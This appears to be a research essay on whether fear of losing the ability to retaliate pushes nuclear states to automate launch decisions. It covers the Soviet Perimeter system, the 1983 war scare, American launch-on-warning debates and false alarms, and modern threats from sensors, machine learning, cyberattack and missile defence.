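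Perimeter could let a leader wait for much stronger evidence of an attack before launching. Suppose he considers launching on a false alarm exactly as bad as failing to retaliate for a real attack. Without Perimeter, he should launch if he thinks the warning is more than 50% likely to be true. If Perimeter gives him a 90% chance of retaliating even if he waits, then waiting through a real attack is, on average, only a tenth as bad as before, and he should launch only if he is more than about 91% sure. This benefit depends on his trusting the system and activating it in time, and the calculation leaves out the chance that Perimeter itself would make a mistake.

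To deter an American attack, Soviet officials repeatedly warned in public that they would answer even a single American nuclear weapon with their full force. Danilevich told Hines that these warnings were propaganda and that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do.

Secrecy also prevented the last step of competitive cueing, because American planners could not have automated their own forces in response to a system they did not know about. Korobushin told Hines about the Dead Hand, unprompted, in December 1992, and the American researcher Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times* in October 1993, both after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Soviet case therefore supports the claim that fear can lead a state to automate, but it provides little evidence about whether its rival would follow.

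### Did the command rockets copy an American system?

In the 1960s the United States fielded the Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS). It replaced the warhead on some Minuteman missiles with a radio transmitter, so that a launch order could still reach American forces if other communications failed. When Hines asked about the Soviet rockets, Danilevich replied, "you had it earlier and we built the same type of system." He remembered ERCS by name, and said that each side measured its progress by the other's successes and failures.

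Korobushin also pointed to an American model, but he described flying command centres that used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. He called them the L-492 and said that the Soviet Union had developed "a similar but better system" in 1977. The US Air Force designated ERCS 494L, so he may have been thinking of ERCS or combining it with the command aircraft.

This testimony is good evidence that Soviet engineers borrowed the idea of the rockets from an American system, though it comes from users and advisers, and no design document confirms it. It is weaker evidence that the Soviet Union built the rockets to imitate the United States, because they addressed the weakest part of Soviet retaliation, the transmission of orders. The motive for building them was fear of decapitation.

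Imitation cannot explain the automatic trigger in the same way, because somebody had to give the order to launch an American ERCS rocket. Danilevich seemed to think that the Americans had gone further. He said that "you had such ideas, and so did we", and at one point described an automatic launch after a massive strike as the same thing the United States had. If Soviet designers shared this impression in the 1970s, they may have been copying an American trigger that did not exist, but nothing in the interviews shows that they shared it.

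### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

Perimeter would have operated only after an attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, used a computer program to estimate whether an attack was becoming more likely. The KGB developed the program, called VRYAN (a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack"), in the mid-1970s. The board described VRYAN in detail, using intelligence reports.

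VRYAN's database held about 40,000 weighted items covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves, and about 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results monthly.

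VRYAN scored Soviet power on a scale where the combined power of the United States was 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and regarded 70 as a desirable margin. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. According to one intelligence report, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score, or that VRYAN was connected to military operations.

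A score of 45 meant that the Soviet Union was weaker relative to the United States, but it was not evidence that Washington was planning an attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. Faster American growth or slower Soviet growth could therefore push the score towards the danger level without any change in American intentions. The board suspected that the numbers nevertheless impressed Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

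The information going into this effort was also biased. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war. Finding signs of those preparations became the top priority for Soviet intelligence officers abroad. Some thought the instructions were badly designed because the deadlines were rushed, and many senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations about Andropov's views. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

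American agencies may have made this worse. They sometimes gave double agents material to pass to the Soviet Union, and the FBI observed that some of it could have suggested that the United States was able to attack first and intended to. Kataev said that intelligence assessments reaching Soviet leaders always leaned towards the greatest possible threat, on the principle that overestimating an opponent was safer than underestimating him. This bias made a false alarm more likely, as in Schelling's warning-system problem.

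How frightened Soviet leaders became is still uncertain. In 1984 American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The board later rejected that judgment, and the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concluded that the scare was real. Kataev remembered the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period", when the Central Committee's defence department kept somebody on duty all night. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, could recall no tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis. But Akhromeev himself told Hines and colleagues that Gordievsky's story was a self-serving falsehood and that the General Staff had not considered war imminent.

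In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge saw signs of this but did not respond. The board judged that they had acted correctly, but by instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack.

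### What Petrov added

Petrov had reported the false alarm of five missiles as a malfunction six weeks earlier, on 26 September 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and relations with the United States were very poor. The Oko satellites had only recently begun to cover all the American missile fields. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

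Petrov did not expect the United States to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, because a first strike that small would leave almost the entire Soviet arsenal intact. He also knew that the warning system was new, did not fully trust it, and had no confirmation from ground radar. The computer rated its report as highly reliable, but that rating was based on what the satellites had detected and did not take these reasons for doubt into account.

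Other safeguards besides Petrov's decision could have kept the false alarm from starting a nuclear war. Under the procedure that Korobushin described to Hines and colleagues, the Soviet Union did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, and only the political leaders could then order a launch. If Petrov had reported a real attack, these leaders, whose own intelligence service was already telling them to expect a surprise strike, would have spent several minutes preparing for one before the radar showed nothing.

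Perimeter as Yarynich described it would not have launched missiles that night even if someone had activated it, because its sensors would have detected no explosions. A rule that launched missiles on satellite warning alone would have started a war. A system triggered by detonations therefore relies on much better evidence than one triggered by a forecast or a flash of light, although it can act only after the first weapons have landed.

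Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even, so his decision was largely a guess. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have reported an attack if they had been on duty that night.

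## The United States to 1991: vulnerable silos and human decisions

During the 1970s American officials also came to doubt that their land-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack. The United States planned this force around 1,000 Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, and Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy them. One remedy was to launch the Minutemen before the Soviet warheads arrived, and analysts working for Congress described a version in which they would launch unless the president intervened. The government adopted the fast launch as an option but still required a human to decide to launch.

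### Two warheads for each silo

Missiles with several independently aimed warheads made a first strike look more advantageous, because one missile could destroy several others in their silos. In the late 1970s Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, showed audiences charts in which two Soviet warheads were enough to destroy a Minuteman that carried three. On that assumption, one Soviet SS-18 missile with ten warheads could destroy five silos and 15 American warheads, and 200 SS-18s could attack all 1,000 silos. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, wrote in an annual report quoted in *Insuring Survivability* (1980) that planners must assume a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the land-based missile force.

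A critic of Nitze's charts told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the charts ignored the roughly 600 missiles the United States had long kept on submarines. The critic also thought American plans would make the silos more tempting targets. A new missile, the MX, would carry ten warheads, so two Soviet warheads could destroy ten American ones.

Congress and the Pentagon therefore agreed to look for a safer place than a silo for the MX missile. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, analysed 11 options in detail and found five feasible.

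| Option | How it would protect the missiles | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple shelters | Hides 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters | The Soviet Union could build enough warheads to attack every shelter |
| Shelters with missile defence | Forces the attacker to spend two warheads on each shelter | The United States would have to amend or leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| Small submarines | Hides missiles 1,000 to 1,500 nautical miles offshore | Deployment was unlikely before 1990 |
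| Large aircraft | Drops missiles in mid-air, where they ignite | Aircraft must take off on warning, or stay airborne at a cost of $80–100 billion |
| Launch under attack | Empties the silos before the warheads arrive | The president must decide within minutes |

The shelter plan would have tied American construction to Soviet production. An attacker with 2,300 warheads could hit half of the 4,600 shelters and expect to destroy half the missiles, while 4,600 warheads could hit them all. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that if Soviet forces kept growing on their recent trend, the United States would need 350 missiles and 8,250 shelters by 1990. Shelters took so long to build that Congress would have had to choose the number before anyone knew how many warheads the Soviet Union was making. This would have been competitive cueing based on a forecast, but it would have led to more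 shelters rather than automation.

The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed nine other proposals, ranging from relying only on bombers and submarines to concluding that the silos were not vulnerable after all.

### Thirty minutes

Launch on warning was the cheapest remedy because the silos already existed. It would cost billions of dollars, while the others would cost tens of billions. Supporters expected it to deter an attack even if no president ever used it. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, made this argument in the early 1970s, according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019). He reasoned that Soviet leaders might decide against a first strike if they could see that Minuteman missiles could launch in time. The physicist Richard Garwin also saw launch on warning as a way to strengthen deterrence, and discussed it in a 1979–80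 article on Minuteman vulnerability.

The Office of Technology Assessment worked out a timetable for a hypothetical future system built for this purpose. The office assumed that Soviet submarines and land-based forces would launch their missiles at the same time.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Satellites count the missiles and identify their types |
| 5 | Satellites indicate whether the targets include the coasts or only the central United States |
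| 5–10 | Submarine missiles can hit Washington |
| 8–15 | Submarine missiles can hit command posts in the central United States |
| 15 | Radars and airborne sensors predict where the remaining warheads will land |
| 20 | The president orders a launch |
| 30 | Soviet warheads reach the silos |

A president who waited for the prediction at minute 15 would have 5 to 10 minutes to decide. A president who decided earlier would not know whether the Soviet Union had spared particular cities, because the satellites could not show this.

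The president's time to decide also depended on how quickly the missiles could launch. RAND analysts estimated in 1975 that the missiles would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision, leaving eight minutes to decide after the radar data arrived. A study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed 11 minutes for the launch crews and four for decoding and sending messages, a total of 15 minutes that would have left no time to decide. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later told the National Security Archive that the crews needed three minutes at most, which would bring the total close to RAND's estimate.

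An attack on the command system could remove even this margin. A 1981 Pentagon report considered a case in which American forces were already on high alert. It found that the first attacks on command and communications would come only 3.5 minutes after the first Soviet submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

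Borning (1987) pointed out that short warning times made computers essential for analysing sensor data and controlling communications. Short warning times also gave planners a reason to consider automating the launch decision itself.

### A response chosen in advance

If submarine missiles destroyed Washington at minute 10, there might be nobody with the authority to order a launch at minute 20. The Office of Technology Assessment described several ways to handle this. The United States could accept that launch on warning would fail. It could let the crews of airborne command posts decide, perhaps with a means for a surviving leader to disarm the missiles in flight. Or the president could choose a response to each pattern of warning data in advance, and that response would go ahead unless he vetoed or changed it.

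Aircrews could carry out these advance instructions, or engineers could wire them into the missile force. Encryption would keep the president's choices secret from the crews. To frustrate spies, the instructions might set only the probability of each response, and the probabilities could change daily with the world situation.

This arrangement would have put the president on the loop, with a veto that would have been lost if the president were killed. It would also have acted on weaker evidence than Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because it could have launched before anything had exploded. The Office of Technology Assessment did not recommend it and left the choice to the highest political authorities.

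### Objections inside the government

American officials had resisted launch on warning from the beginning of the missile age. In an early study, the National Security Council's planning board noted that commanders could recall bombers but not missiles, and questioned whether a warning system alone could justify launching missiles. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office. He would rather have built 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

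Military planners were more willing to launch missiles on warning of an attack. In 1968, staff at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worried that Soviet submarines might detonate warheads above the silos to keep American missiles from launching. They called "fire on warning" the best military answer but judged it "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive thinks this was probably because it would have weakened the president's control.

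False alarms were a persistent objection to launch on warning. A White House briefing paper early in the Nixon administration said that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false, although a new satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, considered launch on warning technically feasible in 1969. But, according to Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’*, he feared its consequences after a false alarm or a small, accidental Soviet attack.

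A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that the president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Confidence in the option would also require a way to transfer authority quickly to a well-briefed survivor if the president could not be reached, which raised constitutional questions.

William Odom, an Army officer on Carter's national security staff, complained in 1979 that the plan aimed many of the missiles at empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later attack. Aiming at silos that were still full might not work either. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), Garwin said that after striking first, the Soviet Union would have its remaining missiles ready to fire as soon as the United States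 launched, so American land-based missiles would arrive too late to destroy them on the ground.

The option Odom opposed entered the American war plan on 1 October 1979. Brown supported it as a temporary way to strengthen deterrence, and officials stressed that it could not replace less vulnerable missiles. President Reagan later signed a directive stating that the United States would not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners very unsure how it would respond.

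Each power was already guessing whether the other would launch its missiles on warning of an attack. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told an American official that neither side would wait if it received such a warning. At arms control talks the next year, General Ogarkov suggested that American military manuals assumed launch on warning. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, thought it would be more dangerous than useful for the Soviets to believe this mistakenly, and he tried to correct them. Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to leave Soviet leaders uncertain.

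Under Carter, American intelligence reported that as much as 70% of the Soviet land-based missile force could be ready to launch in about three minutes. This worried Odom because it reduced the warning the United States might receive. But officials argued for the American option mainly by citing silo vulnerability and deterrence, and the records contain little sign that they wanted to imitate Soviet launch times.

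### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, less than six weeks after launch on warning entered the war plan, simulated data accidentally got into NORAD's computers, which reported a mass attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) briefly recorded this incident in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, and examined two others in detail.

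At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although NORAD said it had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre also received a false report. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off.

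The cause was a faulty integrated circuit in the equipment that sent NORAD's analysis to other command posts. To check its lines, NORAD continuously transmitted messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. On 6 June NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

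Officers recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country depended on computers but was not controlled by them. They also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had dismissed the data, and wondered whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. An enemy might exploit distrust of machines by causing a series of false alarms, so that officers would dismiss the warning of a real attack.

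The June failures also weakened an argument for relying on automatic warning. The McDonnell Douglas analysts had called the chance of matching false alarms from two different sensor systems "infinitesimal". If each system gave one independent ten-minute false alarm a year, the two would overlap only about once in 26,000 years. But the faulty circuit was in equipment that carried the sensors' combined results, so adding sensors would not have prevented the error. It helped that Strategic Air Command also received data directly from the satellites and coastal radars, and could compare it with the combined results.

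Officers used their judgment to filter out most warnings. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. They convened only four of the more senior conferences that followed if a threat seemed possible. Two of these concerned the computer errors of November 1979 and June 1980, one a decaying rocket body, and one a Soviet training launch. None led to the final kind of conference, which would have included the president.

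NORAD responded to the failures with better machines as well as more human checks. It added software to trace messages for errors and gave its officers a display of what they were sending to other command posts, which they could not see before. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from that of responding to it.

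Replacing the computers was slower. NORAD's system was based on a 1968 design but began operating only in 1979. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reported repeated official criticism of the system's outdated hardware and unreliable power supply. Hart and Goldwater complained that the military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded the following year that electronic faults tend to be random, so they seldom look like a plausible attack. It added that people are good at correcting such errors but can also make highly organised ones, such as loading a tape of a simulated attack into a live computer, which machines are poor at correcting. The November 1979 incident closely fits this description. Removing people from the final decision would not have prevented that kind of error, and it would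 have excluded those most likely to catch it.

Missile crews had their own crude safeguard, parking a truck on the silo lid, because someone had thought an unintended launch possible. Security forces rushed to do this in January 1984, when a computer fault produced a message that a Minuteman was starting its launch sequence by itself. According to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, the officer in charge later denied that there had been a real risk of launch.

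### Aircraft, officers and automatic messages

The United States operated a fleet of airborne command posts so that it could still order a launch after an attack. These aircraft could receive warning data, talk to the president and, with proper authority, launch missiles from silos after the ground centres were destroyed. In a crisis the president or another official could board one, although this might alarm the public or the Soviet Union.

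President Eisenhower also predelegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in letters to senior commanders. Kennedy's advisers thought this was likely to lead to an unauthorised launch, but Kennedy neither issued new letters nor revoked the old ones. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command believed he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with Kennedy.

Blair's account of the instructions, reported by the National Security Archive, suggests that commanders with predelegated authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack before using it, but not for evidence of massive destruction. Congressional hearings in 1974 established that no officer could initiate the use of nuclear weapons without authority from the president or his successor. Predelegation is compatible with that rule only if the president has given the authority beforehand.

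Automation was most extensive after the decision to launch, in the transmission of orders. The Strategic Air Command Control System, in use from 1968, carried orders from the command centres over a ground network of computers and land lines, so an attack that destroyed the centres could also disable it. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, the American counterpart of the Soviet command rockets, could then broadcast the order, but only after a person had decided to launch a rocket. Faults could delay or garble a message in either system, but a sensor reading could not trigger a launch order. The United States could therefore make orders more likely to get through, the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, without letting a false warning trigger a launch automatically.

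These measures did not solve the problem of decapitation. The 1981 Pentagon report judged the chance of reliably launching on warning to be extremely low, and its findings helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend more on command and communications.

### Submarines, law and habit

Submarines explain much of the American restraint. As long as the Soviet Union could not track them, it could attack them with land-based missiles only by bombarding huge areas of ocean at random. RAND analysts in 1975 wanted the technical ability to launch on warning, but did not think the survival of silo-based missiles was important enough to justify such a dangerous commitment. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar argument about an attack on Washington, the case in which a preset response would have been most useful. If the surviving submarines, bombers and cruise missiles were enough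 for an all-out war, the United States could accept a failure to launch on warning.

The Soviet Union also had missile submarines but still built Perimeter, perhaps because it relied on submarines less than the United States did. A State Department report under Carter described land-based missiles as the Soviet Union's "prime retaliatory force", so a threat to those missiles and their command links endangered more of its ability to retaliate than a similar threat to the United States would have.

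Submarines also needed orders, and they did not protect the people who would send them. For that problem, the two governments' attitudes to their officers mattered more. American presidents had given senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, while Soviet leaders apparently had not. Washington could therefore rely on trusted officers to send the orders, a task that Moscow gave partly to sensors and rockets.

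Law was probably a weaker barrier. It determined who could succeed the president and made a rapid transfer of authority awkward, but it had not prevented predelegation. The Office of Technology Assessment was unsure whether letting a preset response go ahead would count as delegating the president's authority, because the president would have chosen the response himself.

The effects of habit and political principle are harder to separate from the effect of having submarines. McNamara preferred building a huge missile force to relying on launch on warning, but the United States could afford such a force. The planners who called launch on warning politically unacceptable in 1968 expected that objections might fade as warning systems improved, and 11 years later the option was in the war plan. The rule that a human must make the decision lasted longer, but no American government had to defend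 it after losing confidence in its submarines. Nitze's position in 1970 suggests how strong the pressure from such a loss could have been. He considered launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis, yet thought the United States might be forced to adopt it if its silos seemed even theoretically vulnerable.

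## 1991 to today: new threats to the ability to retaliate

Late in the Cold War, Soviet and American planners worried that accurate missiles could destroy their silos. Missiles have since become far more accurate, and satellites, drones and software now help attackers look for weapons that survive by hiding. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that these advances are making it harder for states to protect their arsenals. If they are right, the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, which supposedly pushes states towards automation, is justified. Otherwise, a state could accept the risks of automation to guard against a threat that barely exists.

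### Accuracy, sensors and smaller arsenals

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them, or having so many that some will survive. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press summarise their case against relying on any of these methods. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and, by their estimate, about a 90% chance by 2017.

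If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive the 1985 warheads and about two would survive the modern ones. Even with the modern warheads, the attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying all 200 silos. A third warhead for each silo would raise that chance to 82%.

Lieber and Press think that greater accuracy has made hardening less effective, and that better sensors are doing the same to concealment, though more slowly. Arms reductions since the Cold War have also left attackers with fewer targets. They expect the most powerful states to keep their arsenals secure, and weaker states with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

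They also recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons, partly because it will develop the necessary sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway. A rival may therefore feel threatened by American technology even if nobody in Washington is planning a first strike.

### Finding a mobile launcher

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002) concluded from that war and from Kosovo that hiding among woods, buildings and civilian traffic works, particularly for long-range mobile missiles.

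A nuclear missile may be harder to hide because of the people who travel with it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that the missile needs guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew. These groups have to communicate, and an enemy can listen in.

Satellites can now photograph the same place much more often than they could in 1991. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two French satellites from that period, which could photograph a chosen place once a day, with a commercial fleet of 21 that averages six times a day. Its owner, Planet, plans to reach 30. But cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of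 hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Aircraft and drones can carry it, but they cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime and are exposed to air defences in war. Radar satellites avoid both problems but are expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites that could image a given area 20–40% of the time. Imaging it 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, and each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

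Companies now build small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these survey ground about 100 times more slowly than the large ones, so it would take roughly 8,800 of them to survey ground as fast as 88 large satellites. The 8,800 would cost $44–88 billion before launch and operation, at best half the price of the 88 large ones.

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites and modeled their use in attacks on a strong and a weaker nuclear power. He found that tracking mobile missile launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that cheap countermeasures would defeat such a system, and judged it unlikely to endanger mobile missiles.

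Machine learning could help with the next problem, recognising a launcher in a huge number of images. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought software trained on pictures of launchers, some of which China parades through Beijing, could shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

The defender can make the pictures misleading. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like a common lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an attacker could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Decoys and netting over roads are simpler methods. A defender can also keep its best tricks for wartime, so the attacker cannot train its software on them or know beforehand how well the software will work.

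### From finding a launcher to destroying it

Horowitz stresses in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker who has located a launcher must still send the location to a weapon, which must then reach the launcher while it keeps moving.

An example with invented but plausible figures shows how much this matters. A launcher drives at 40 km/h, and a nuclear explosion within 5 km destroys it. The attacker needs 10 minutes to recognise the launcher and order a strike, and a long-range missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If satellites pass at regular intervals, the last sighting is on average half an interval old when the attacker decides to strike.

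| Surveillance and weapon | Time from last sighting to impact | Distance the launcher could cover | Area to strike | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six passes a day, long-range missile | 160 minutes | 107 km | 35,700 km² | 455 |
| 30 passes a day, long-range missile | 64 minutes | 43 km | 5,700 km² | 73 |
| Continuous tracking, long-range missile | 40 minutes | 27 km | 2,200 km² | 28 |
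| Continuous tracking, missile 10 minutes away | 20 minutes | 13 km | 560 km² | 7 |

The number of warheads needed is the area to strike divided by the area one warhead covers. It grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the number to a quarter. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples it, which is why Winter-Levy counts faster driving among the cheap countermeasures.

The table assumes that launchers can drive anywhere in the country. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so an attacker could ignore places they cannot reach. If roads and machine learning together cut the area to a tenth, an attacker with continuous tracking would need about three warheads per launcher instead of 28. Destroying 100 launchers would then take about 300 warheads rather than 2,800. If a weapon could be redirected in flight, one might be enough for each launcher. The pessimists' case depends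 on such improvements, and on the defender failing to offset them.

### Finding all of them at once

A first strike that destroys most of an arsenal can still end in disaster for the attacker. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers should expect five to survive, and has about a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. That chance rises to 37% if the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and to about 90% if it has a 99.9% chance.

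These odds assume that the attempts are independent, which makes the defender's chances look better than they are. If one intercepted radio network revealed every launcher's location, they would all be lost together. But one good decoy design could also save many of them.

The attacker also has to strike all the launchers at nearly the same moment, because any it leaves for later can fire or scatter. This is much easier before the launchers leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state whose satellites can detect a rival preparing to disperse its forces could be tempted to attack first, even if it could never track those forces on the road.

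### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are very quiet, and the ocean is getting noisier as shipping increases. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because their crews cannot detect each other.

He describes how AI might change this. Software would combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, while underwater drones patrolled continuously. The case for radar looks weak. Fetter and Sankaran write that a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite could perhaps detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

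Underwater drones have limits that better software does not remove. Horowitz notes that they are small and have little power, and that underwater communication is poor, so a drone that hears a submarine may be unable to report it in time for anyone to act. Even watching only the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take a very large number of sensors, better batteries and smaller electronics.

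The pessimists have a better argument from history. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at trailing them between the 1960s and the 1980s, because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through chokepoints such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He doubts that this trailing could ever have supported a disarming strike. Even if he is right, the episode shows that submarines can lose much of their protection for years.

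An attacker also has very little room for error at sea, since one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. An attacker with a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines would have only a 35% chance of sinking all ten.

### Cyberattack on command networks

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the danger depends on how the command network is laid out. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them keeps working when some fail, while one with a few large hubs can collapse when it loses a single hub. Governments often accept hubs in nuclear command because they want to limit how many people can order a launch.

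Modern warning networks have many sensors, so disabling a few achieves little. The small number of centres that process the sensors' data are more tempting targets. Command centres would be even more valuable targets, but they are also the hardest to get into. According to the article, false data is more dangerous than a shutdown. If a centre shuts down, there are backups, but operators who discover that some of their data is false may stop trusting all of it.

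Automation is a poor answer to this threat because it could give hackers more to attack. According to the article, the algorithms that sort warning data are especially open to manipulation, which operators find harder to notice as the software grows more complex.

Attackers cannot test their malware on the real network, because a rival that noticed the test could mistake it for the start of a war. They also have to keep their access secret for years. Winter-Levy therefore expects cyberattack mainly to buy time for other attacks. Even cutting the link may not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if the country has been destroyed.

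New technology can also make command links more robust. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing or backing up a few large communication satellites with thousands of small ones, which an enemy could not easily destroy. A government that feared losing contact with its forces could do this without automating any decision.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

Missile defence most threatens a country's ability to retaliate when a first strike has already destroyed much of its arsenal. A system that could stop 50 warheads would hardly matter against an attack with 1,000, but if a first strike left the country with only 60, the same system would stop all but 10.

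President Trump ordered a national missile defence in January 2025 and soon named it Golden Dome. That May, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, he said it would take three years and cost $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly like the one he ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

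More than 60% of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that they could engage only ten missiles at once. The number is so low because the interceptors circle the Earth and have to reach a missile within minutes of its launch, when few of them are close enough.

Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) adds that the system could fully engage an attack by North Korea, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it. This will not entirely reassure Russia or China, which worry about what the system could do to the few missiles they would have left after an American first strike. Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system* reports that the budget office also warned that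 the system might lead a major power to enlarge its smaller raids.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, replied that the $1.2 trillion estimate did not reflect current plans. Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) reports that the programme's defenders would not explain exactly where they disagreed with it. By spring 2026 the Space Force had made 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion, with 12 companies for prototype space interceptors, according to MeriTalk. Some of the firms plan a demonstration in 2027. Guetlein has said that the Pentagon will not put the interceptors into production if it cannot afford enough of them.

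Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, doubt that cheaper satellites would solve the problem. They calculate that a constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, and that the United States would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. They also judge that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures. Winter-Levy similarly points out that decoys often cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

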